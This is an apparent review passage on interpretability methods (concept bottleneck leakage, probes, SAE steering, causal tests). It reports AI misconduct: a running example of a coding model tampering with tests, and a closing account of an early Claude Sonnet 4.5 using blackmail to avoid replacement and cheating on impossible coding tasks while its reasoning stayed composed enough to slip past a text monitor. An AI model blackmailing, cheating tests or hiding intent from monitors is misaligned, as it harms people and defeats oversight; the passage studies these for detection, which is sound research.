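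Parisini and colleagues call it "concept frustration" when a missing concept contradicts the relationship between known ones. On the Earth's surface, for instance, moving towards the North Pole means moving away from the South Pole, but digging down can bring a traveller closer to both. In 600 synthetic datasets, frustration significantly reduced the accuracy of concept bottleneck models. An unrestricted model was about equally accurate whether the missing concept contradicted or reinforced the known ones, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

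The ceiling assumes that the model uses only the true values of the concepts. A trained bottleneck can exceed it through leakage.

### Buying accuracy back with a side channel

A side channel lets extra information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts. It can be, for example, a vector of unnamed numbers that the model computes from the input. Adding one often brings accuracy up to that of an unrestricted model, but the named concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

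In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure this trade-off by running the model twice. In the second run, they replace the side channel's content with something independent of the input, such as its average distribution over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Adding a penalty for differences between the two runs substantially reduced this reliance, and researchers can adjust the penalty to balance accuracy against interpretability.

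The score also limits how accurate the model can be without its side channel. Suppose a yes/no classifier is right 90% of the time and has a score of 60%. Removing the side channel changes 40% of its predictions, and at most 10% can change from wrong to right. Its accuracy from the concepts alone is therefore between 50% and 70%. A model trained on the concepts alone might do better, since it would have to make full use of them.

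Side channels can make up for a linear final layer's limits as well as for missing concepts. Suppose the outcome occurs when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the outcome completely, but a weighted sum of them can't represent the rule, so a model with a linear final layer would still need its side channel. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network would let the model represent the rule without a side channel, but people would find it harder to follow how the concepts lead to the prediction.

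### When the cost is small and when it is large

Interpretability sacrifices almost no predictive power when a few latents or concepts capture nearly everything relevant and the test inputs resemble the training data. One latent was enough to detect "living room" in English, and about 20 were enough to detect harmful intent in familiar kinds of prompt. Poor labels can also remove the advantage of a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 labels from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. A single latent was about as accurate as logistic regression when measured against the corrected labels, and considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

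Interpretability greatly reduces predictive power when the inputs change in ways the latents don't cover, when the concepts have too little training data, or when the outcome depends on something outside the named concepts, such as the strictness of the prompt in the tampering example.

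## Does the feature carry only the concept it is named after?

A concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage. Leakage sometimes lets a concept bottleneck model predict more accurately than would be possible from the concepts alone. A probe on a language model can have the same problem, but researchers have studied it most closely in bottleneck models.

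### How a concept bottleneck model learns

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into bottleneck models by giving one layer as many units as concepts. The part of the network before this layer, g, estimates the concepts from the image. The part after it, f, predicts the label from those estimates. In their model for knee x-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis.

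They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, f receives g's estimates for the first time.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the quantity to minimise is the label error plus λ times the concept error.

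With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. With λ close to zero, the network is free to ignore the concepts.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 20%, and an unrestricted network 17.5%. The joint model's concept estimates were only slightly more accurate than the others', with an error rate of 3.1% instead of 3.4%. This may explain some of its four-point gain, but joint training also lets the estimates encode any other information that helps predict the label.

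### How 0.73 can contain a second fact

Suppose a bottleneck model monitors a coding model and has a single concept, "the task is impossible". The coding model tampers with tests only when the task is impossible and the prompt is loose. Four kinds of run are equally common:

| Task | Prompt | True concept | Concept value | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | strict | 0 | 0.04 | no |
| Solvable | loose | 0 | 0.04 | no |
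| Impossible | strict | 1 | 0.73 | no |
| Impossible | loose | 1 | 0.96 | yes |

If we count every value above 0.5 as "impossible", the concept value is always right. Someone who knows only the true concept can predict tampering correctly in at most 75% of runs, because only half of the impossible tasks lead to tampering. But f can use a threshold of 0.85 and predict it correctly every time. Both 0.73 and 0.96 count as "impossible", and the difference between them reflects how strict the prompt is, which isn't one of the concepts.

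Joint training favors this difference. With the usual logarithmic error, a value of 0.73 for a concept that is present gives an error of −ln 0.73, or 0.31, while 0.96 gives 0.04. Having the lower value in a quarter of the runs therefore adds about 0.07 to the average concept error. But it also lowers the label error by up to 0.35, because f no longer has to guess on impossible tasks. The total error therefore falls for any λ below about 5. A larger λ may only shrink the difference rather than remove it, since a smaller difference adds less concept error and a sufficiently sensitive f could still use it.

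Leakage also occurs without this reward. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then classified the digits as odd or even using only the first network's values for the two concepts. Both concepts were false for every image, so the true labels would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. The values helped because they depend on how far an image is from each concept's boundary, and digits of different shapes lie at different distances.

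Joint training made the problem much worse when a concept was missing. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. The true values of those two facts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the third fact with an AUROC of about 0.75.

One remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, and accuracy dropped from a high level to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the images, so rounding isn't a complete solution. Independent training also helps,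 because f can't learn what 0.73 implies as opposed to 0.96.

### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a simple measure:

Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy attainable from the true concepts, 0)

In the invented example, Λ = 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25. Λ was slightly larger in an experiment on small pictures of clothing, where the eight concepts, such as "tops", can't distinguish a shirt from a pullover. A classifier that received the true concepts was right 60% of the time, but an ordinary bottleneck model reached 91%, so Λ was 0.31. Making each type of garment depend only on the concepts relevant to it reduced accuracy to 57% and Λ to zero.

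Λ can be zero even when there is a lot of leakage. In the usual version of the bird data, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, and the true concepts identify the species perfectly. No model can beat 100% accuracy, so Λ is zero regardless of what the units contain. Λ is also zero when a model loses accuracy through bad concept estimates and regains only part of it through leakage, because its accuracy is still below what the true concepts allow.

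A measure that looks at one concept at a time avoids the first of these problems. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced scores based on mutual information I, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes the score for a concept's leakage about the label as

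max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the concept value, c the true concept, y the label and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. In the tampering example, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true concept removes 0.31 bits of that and the concept value removes all of it, so the score is 0.50/0.81, or 0.62.

A low score doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this kind of score for four architectures. The one with the lowest score, 0.0017, predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

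### Setting a concept to its true value

Bottleneck models also allow a more practical test, in which a person replaces a concept estimate with its true value and f recomputes the label. If the unit carries only its concept and f uses the concept properly, these corrections should improve predictions on average. In the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade (on a scale of 0 to 3) from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse.

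In the invented example, correcting 0.73 to 1 for an impossible task with a strict prompt takes the value past f's threshold of 0.85, so f now wrongly predicts tampering. Correcting every run lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%. The clothing model's accuracy also fell as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more of its concepts, from 91% to about the 60% that the true concepts allow.

### Should leakage be removed?

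Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how researchers train these models. Training requires each unit to contain all the information needed to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A group of numbers that encoded the entire image would meet this requirement.

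Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which penalises whatever a unit contains beyond its concept. For a yes/no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the tampering example, the target would be 3 for both kinds of impossible task, whatever the prompt. They also add random noise to each unit, which should make very small differences between values hard to use.

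To test this, they withheld some properties of the images from the concept set and measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with models trained under the strongest penalty. Values are in per cent. The first two datasets contain simple scenes with a few controlled properties, and the others contain photographs.

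| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The results for the simple scenes support the argument well. Almost all of the ordinary models' accuracy came from information outside the concepts. They even kept some information useless for the label, such as the orientation of the scene in Shapes3D. On photographs, however, the remedy reduced the measured leakage much less, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

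The measure can also miss leakage that matters. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls, so the units presumably still carried information about the object's shape, which was the label.

Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower accuracy as appropriate, because the concepts don't contain enough information for higher accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar remedy reduced leakage without loss of accuracy. Perhaps the concepts in its tests already covered most of what the label depended on.

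*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage is usually the wrong goal, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and few people will use an interpretable model that is much less accurate. On this view, leakage can be benign if the leaked information supplies what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and each concept's contribution to the label stays in the part of the model that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for label errors that remain when every concept has its true value.

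The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and compared an independently trained bottleneck with a model that had a large side channel of 500 extra unnamed units. The side-channel model was much more accurate (73.3% against 47.6%) and estimated the named concepts about equally well (AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939). It also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models. The overlap was 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points, and 2.0 for a leaky model without the penalty.

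This is good evidence that leakage need not change how a model uses its named concepts. But comparing the five largest weights says little about 500 unnamed units, which could each have a small weight and together produce most of the 26-point gain. The leaked information in this model also has units of its own, so the named units can stay relatively clean. The experiment is therefore a better defence of side channels than of a concept value such as 0.73 that mixes two facts. (Espinosa Zarlenga reports that the same penalty makes several other leaky designs respond properly to corrections.)

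The paper also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses the prediction with the label. A leak-free model computes its prediction from the concept values alone, so those values fully explain the prediction, even if it is wrong because a relevant concept is missing. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting well-controlled leakage about the label when concepts are incomplete but considering leakage from one concept into another always undesirable.

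Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments gives a reason to trust the intervention test less. A network trained with the new penalty, but with no term for estimating concepts, still improved when 22 of its units were set to the true concept values. Without intervention, those units predicted their concepts with an AUROC of only 0.81. Improvement under intervention therefore shows that later layers use true concept values well, but a unit can pass this test and still contain much besides its concept.

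Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, found a gap in the definition of benign leakage. They prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly, and the sufficiency condition as closely as we like, but correcting a concept can still increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, suppose the unnamed units flag concept estimates that are probably wrong, and f reverses the flagged estimates. If someone corrects an estimate but leaves its flag in place, f will reverse the correct value.

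They also distinguish correcting every concept from correcting only some, which is what people would normally do. Using 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, they trained models with side channels and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without the penalty from the earlier paper, but lowered it by 0.0019 with the penalty. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some stage than before any corrections.

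That percentage overstates the harm, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises even slightly at any of its many intermediate stages. The largest increase averaged only 0.0054. A second penalty, on any single correction that raises the loss, reduced this to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the label unexplained, so corrections are least reliable in the models that most need leakage.

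### Checking a probe on a language model

A probe trained on M, like the first half of a sequentially trained bottleneck, is trained without labels of Y, but its score can still vary with things other than M. If the tampering probe gives impossible tasks a score of 0.73 under strict prompts and 0.96 under loose ones, it will predict tampering better than a perfect yes/no measure of whether the task is impossible. The researchers might take this as strong support for their theory about impossible tasks, even though prompt strictness accounts for part of the result.

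Selecting a probe can create the same pressure as joint training. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for M at each of forty layers and keeps the one that best predicts tampering. This favours probes that happen to carry information about tampering beyond what M provides. Choosing the layer by how well the probe predicts M avoids that particular pressure.

To check for leakage, the researcher can compare only runs with the same true M. Suppose the model tampers in 60 of 200 runs on impossible tasks, and the probe's AUROC for tampering among these runs is 0.70. A probe that carried only a yes/no M would score about 0.5. The standard error is about 0.04, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

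The researcher should repeat the comparison for solvable tasks, although there may be too few tampering runs among them to learn much. If M has several levels, the researcher should make a separate comparison at each level, since subtracting a linear fit on M can leave some of M's influence behind.

Another version of this control is to fit two predictors of Y, one from M alone and one from M and the probe's score, and compare them on held-out runs. Almudévar and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure leakage, predicting withheld image properties instead of Y.

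The task-badness study by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues similarly controlled for whether a task was possible. All of its coding tasks were impossible, so the AUROC of 0.77 for cheating in Qwen can't have come from a difference between possible and impossible tasks. Showing whether the signal carried anything beyond task badness would require comparing runs that were going equally badly.

An AUROC above 0.5 at a fixed M doesn't prove that the probe measures a variable other than M. In the tampering example, the labels record whether a task is impossible, not whether the model represents it as impossible, so a probe that picks up this difference measures M better than the labels do. The model might also represent impossibility in degrees, which a yes/no label can't capture.

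To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can also hold a suspected variable fixed. If the AUROC drops from 0.70 to about 0.5 among impossible tasks with equally strict prompts, the strictness of the prompt probably explains the extra predictive power. When there are no examples of tampering, the researcher can still test whether the probe's score differs between strict and loose prompts on the same impossible tasks. An AUROC of 0.5 for Y is limited evidence that the probe carries only the concept it is named after, because the probe may carry other information that is unrelated to tampering in these runs but related to it elsewhere.

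A probe that fails the control can still help detect tampering as long as the extra variable keeps the same relationship with tampering. But its score needs a different description, because the rise from 0.73 to 0.96 came from a change in the prompt and doesn't show that the model became more certain its task was impossible.

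## Does the feature drive the behaviour or only accompany it?

Even if a probe detects only the concept it is named after, the variable it reads may not influence the behaviour. The network may represent M for some other purpose and compute Y from something that tends to occur alongside M. To test whether the feature drives the behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes too.

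### Why a readable variable may go unused

In a language model, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so information often stays in the activation after the network has stopped using it. A probe can use any direction in the activation, including those that later layers don't respond to.

A rough linear model shows how far apart reading and influence can be. Let L be the model's tendency to take an action, such as tampering with a test. Suppose that L = g · a plus a constant, where g holds the weight that the rest of the network gives to each dimension of the activation a. The probe's value is F = w · a, with w scaled to length 1. Over many inputs, the correlation between F and L is

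r(F,L) = wᵀΣg / √(wᵀΣw × gᵀΣg)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. If we steer by adding s times w to the activation, L changes by

s(w · g)

The covariances affect the correlation but not the result of steering. Suppose one dimension represents "this task is impossible" and another represents "the tests keep failing", each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The probe for impossibility is w = (1, 0). If the later layers use only the second dimension when the model decides whether to tamper, then g = (0, 1). The probe has a correlation of 0.9 with L, but steering along it doesn't change L. The impossibility of the task does lead to tampering here, but only by making the tests fail, not through the model's representation of the task as impossible.

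A feature can also drive the behaviour but predict it badly. Suppose the network uses both dimensions equally, so g = (1, 1), but they are unrelated and the first has a variance of 0.01. Steering by one unit along either dimension has the same effect on L, but the first correlates with L at only about 0.1. It hardly varies in ordinary runs, so it accounts for little of the difference between runs that end in tampering and runs that don't.

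Adding a feature's direction to the activation tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the network needs the feature. A removal test can miss a feature that the network uses, because another part of the network may supply the same information. Removing any direction may also damage the network's performance in general, so the test needs a control.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used such a control on two small Qwen models. They extracted eight emotion directions and trained probes that read only those eight values to tell positive tweets from negative ones. The probes were right 88.66% of the time in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. But removing all eight directions reduced the models' own accuracy only slightly more than removing a matched random set, by 2.39 percentage points in the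 smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On a second dataset, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Either the models make little use of these directions when they classify sentiment, or they can get the same information elsewhere.

### Predicting wrong answers from the mechanism

Huang and colleagues investigated whether the features a network uses are also better predictors of its behaviour, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their Y is whether Llama-3 8B answers correctly. They used five tasks:

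- completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- judging whether a price lies between two others
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter

Earlier research had worked out how language models solve the first two tasks and partly explained how they solve the others. M is a variable in the mechanism a model uses to solve a task. In the name task, for example, M is whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Huang and colleagues used DAS to find the part of the activation that holds M, then tried two new ways of predicting whether an answer is correct.

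The first, counterfactual simulation, tests whether M has the expected effect when moved into other inputs:

1. Run the model on a new input, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Record its answer and the part of the activation that holds M. If the answer is "Mary", M should be "first".
2. Choose a verified input, meaning one that the model answers correctly, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Ann gave a ball to". The correct answer is "Tom", the second name.
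3. Run the model on the verified input with the recorded part inserted. If that part holds "first", the answer should change to "Ann".
4. Repeat this with other verified inputs. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer, or the average probability of that answer.

The score estimates P(Y | M) by averaging over everything else in the activation. It is high if the value of M taken from the new input determines the answer in any context. If unfamiliar wording has left M unclear, the score drops, and a low score predicts a wrong answer. But when the expected answer comes from the model's own output, a clear but mistaken value of M can also score well, so the method should detect these errors less reliably than those caused by an unclear M.

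The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to recognise the values of M from the same part of the activation. Its score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. Computing the score takes about half a run of the model, because the run can stop partway, whereas counterfactual simulation needs an extra run for every verified input. Neither method needs the examples of wrong answers that an ordinary probe for correctness requires.

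Huang and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary correctness probes and with confidence scores, which average the log-probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer. They tested all of them on the original kinds of input and on ten altered versions, two per task. The alterations included typos, rephrasing, a different currency and distracting text, all of which made the model less accurate. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

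On the original inputs, an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt did almost as well as counterfactual simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.90. On the altered inputs, counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten tests and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the name task, its AUROC was 0.999 on the original sentences and 0.997 when the names came from another language. Value probing did worse overall, averaging 0.77 on the original inputs and 0.75 on the altered ones, though it did better than the last-token probe on the altered inputs, where that probe averaged 0.71.

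Those comparisons change both the method and the feature. To isolate the feature, we can compare two ordinary probes that used the same correctness labels but different parts of the activation. The table gives their AUROCs on two tasks.

| Task and inputs | Probe on the last prompt token | Probe on the causal variable |
|---|---|---|
| Names, original sentences | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Names from another language | 0.607 | 0.806 |
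| Names, rephrased sentences | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Facts, original questions | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Facts, another language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.858 | 0.917 |

The two probes did equally well on the original factual questions, so no test on familiar inputs could have shown which was better. After the changes, the probe on the causal variable was clearly better. On the exam questions, the two performed almost equally, probably because the causal variable was itself at the last token.

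Features with a stronger causal effect generally predicted correctness better, but some parts of the early layers had strong effects on the answer and were still poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these parts easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. These variables resemble the feature in the second example above, which drives the output but hardly varies between good and bad runs.

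The main limitation is that someone must already know at least part of the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues could use only a mechanism for choosing among options. On the original exam questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence scores. DAS also assumes that M lies along linear directions. The researchers expect automated methods to help propose mechanisms in future.

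Tampering with tests is harder to predict. Counterfactual simulation predicts failure when a mechanism for solving the task stops working, but a model may represent the task well and still tamper with the tests. These results are good evidence for preferring features that the network uses, but they don't provide a method for predicting misconduct.

### Latents that detect and latents that promote

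The AxBench results showed that linear probes and SAE latents that detect a concept well can still steer badly. Arad and colleagues offer an explanation for latents, based on two scores.

Both scores use a list of 20 tokens for each latent. The researchers make this list by applying the network's final output weights directly to the latent's direction and taking the tokens with the highest resulting values. The input score measures whether the latent responds to these tokens. To calculate it, the researchers collect up to 100 passages that strongly activate the latent, find the token in each where the latent is most active, and calculate the share of those tokens that are on the list.

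The output score, as mentioned earlier, measures how much more likely these tokens become when the researchers amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, here "In my experience,". They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the amount by which amplification raises

(1 − r/V) × p

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B is most active on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with this latent made the model write about a teacher, and strong steering made it repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22, whose listed tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

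The "primary" latent steers badly because it encodes the word that has just occurred, which later layers use to predict the next one. Amplifying it has much the same effect as inserting "primary" into the text, so the model continues with "school". Even latents with high scores on both measures tend to have this problem. For example, amplifying one for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. Steering with all the latents produced texts with an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no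 difference.

This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. The part of the AxBench improvement from filtering is better evidence, since another language model judged the answers there.

The scores also work best for concepts with characteristic words. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have intermediate roles. A latent for "this task is impossible" might well be one of these, and could affect a coding model's actions many steps later without making any particular word more likely after "In my experience,". A low output score is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no influence on tampering.

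### Neighbouring latents

Two later papers examine how a latent's relation to other latents affects steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that steer with many latents at once. These methods rank latents by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation between desired and undesired outputs, and use the top k. Liu and colleagues varied k from 100 to 1,500 on three tasks, including making text less toxic. As they added lower-ranked latents, steering improved at first, then levelled off or got worse.

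They also kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it appears, since the best of 32 noisy results would probably beat the original set even if the ranking were sound.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one broad concept with several similar latents. Some of these may rank low even though they are useful for steering. To correct for this, they take the highest-ranked latents, add the latents whose directions are most similar to theirs, and weight each added latent according to its similarity.

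The method raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B, but typically by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%. The method depends on the quality of the initial ranking. One of the five latents that ranked highest for reducing toxicity was described as "medical test results and their implications", and its nearest neighbour responded to punctuation.

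Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether an SAE's weights could be used to predict how strongly a latent needs amplifying. They measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Latents whose directions were close to those of many others usually needed less steering. In Gemma-2 9B, the rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546 at layer 20. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1 8B and disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2 2B.

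The likely reason is that the latents' directions overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding α units of one also adds αc units along the other. Steering with a latent in a crowded region therefore also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, and if those neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up.

The crowding measure might save some trial and error, but it ranks latents without predicting the steering strength needed. The study also covers only refusal, and its keyword-based classifier detected just 57.5% of refusals. If the study's explanation is right and a latent is easy to steer with because it pushes its neighbours, the change in behaviour doesn't show that the named latent was responsible. A researcher could check this by steering with only the part of the latent's direction that is perpendicular to its neighbours' directions.

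### The most selective latents

A researcher looking for a latent that tracks M will naturally prefer the one that responds most exclusively to it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether such latents also have the largest effect. The test was part of a five-stage procedure: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting candidate features, intervening on them, testing them on changed inputs, and evaluating them as monitors.

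In GPT-2 Small, an SAE trained on layer 9 was tested on the name task. For each of 16 names, it had at least one latent that was strongly active when that name was the answer and much less active when it was the wrong name. Removing one of these latents reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores (before conversion to probabilities) by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7, on prompts where the latent's name was the answer. Other prompts were almost unaffected. Even with 15 of these latents removed at once, the model answered 98.4% of prompts correctly, so each latent contributed to the answer but wasn't necessary for it.

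For the ten latents that best separated the two roles, Munigety calculated a selectivity ratio, the average activation when the name was the answer divided by the average when it was the wrong name. Latents with higher ratios tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56). The latent for "Sid" had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34, while the latent for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16.

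With ten latents, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the true correlation could be zero. The latent for "Dan" had the lowest ratio and one of the weakest effects. Ratios this large arise mainly because the denominator is close to zero, which shows that the latent is barely active elsewhere but not that it has a large effect when active. The study is good evidence against treating selectivity as a measure of influence, but weak evidence that selective latents generally have smaller effects.

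A test with reworded prompts is more informative. Munigety replaced "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave…" with sentences of the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed…". The latents remained strongly active and still detected their names with an AUROC of 1.00, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. One of the attention heads that move the right name into the answer had almost the same effect as before.

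A change of wording can therefore leave the first link intact while halving the feature's influence on the output. That loss matters a great deal if the aim is to change the answer by changing the latent, but not if it is only to detect which name the model is representing. GPT-2 Small is a very small model by current standards, and the SAE had only 1,024 latents, so these figures may not hold for larger systems.

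### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In its study of emotion concepts, Anthropic found features without using examples of the behaviour and then tested whether those features drive it. The features come from the stories described earlier about 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The researchers used activations only from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

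To remove likely confounds, they then recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions along which these varied, and projected out enough of them to account for half the variance. This made the features less noisy, though the main findings also held without it. They acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

To check the first link, the researchers varied a number in an otherwise fixed prompt. In one example, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, activation just before the model's reply rose for the "afraid" feature and fell for the "calm" feature. Because the wording barely changed, the features must reflect what the number means.

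The researchers next wrote 64 activities, including "be trusted with something important to someone" and helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them. They presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and used the choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity. Separately, they measured the emotion features as the model read each activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for the "blissful" feature and −0.74 for the "hostile" feature.

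In the intervention, the model was steered with one emotion at a time while it read half of the activities, and it read the other half without steering. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now be chosen in about 77% of its comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a feature predicted preference and how far steering with it changed preference was 0.85.

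In this experiment, the features that best predicted the choice also had the most influence on it, unlike the linear probes in AxBench. General disruption from steering can't easily explain the result, because it wouldn't make some activities more attractive and others less so depending on the emotion.

However, the 35 emotions don't provide 35 independent tests. The emotion features vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and the researchers chose emotions to span a wide range of correlations. The figure of 0.85 may therefore largely reflect a single pleasant-unpleasant direction. It is good evidence that this direction affects the model's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that "blissful" affects them differently from other pleasant emotions.

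The same features also affected misconduct. In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that steering with the "desperate" feature increased this rate and steering with "calm" reduced it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

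Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage. A researcher who tried only one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the feature. Measuring only the blackmail rate would also have misled them, because the rate stops rising while the behaviour gets worse in another way.

In the coding tests, the model could meet the requirements only by cheating. One task was to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" feature rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test data, and fell once the tests passed.

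Steering away from "calm" made the model cheat, with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Someone monitoring only the text for signs of desperation would have missed those cases.

A monitor based on the feature could raise false alarms, because the emotion features mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, which may be the user's or a character's. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" first became active when the model read the executive's desperate emails, before it wrote anything. The monitor would have to distinguish this from the later rise, when the model was deciding what to do. Anthropic also stresses that none of these results show that the model feels anything.

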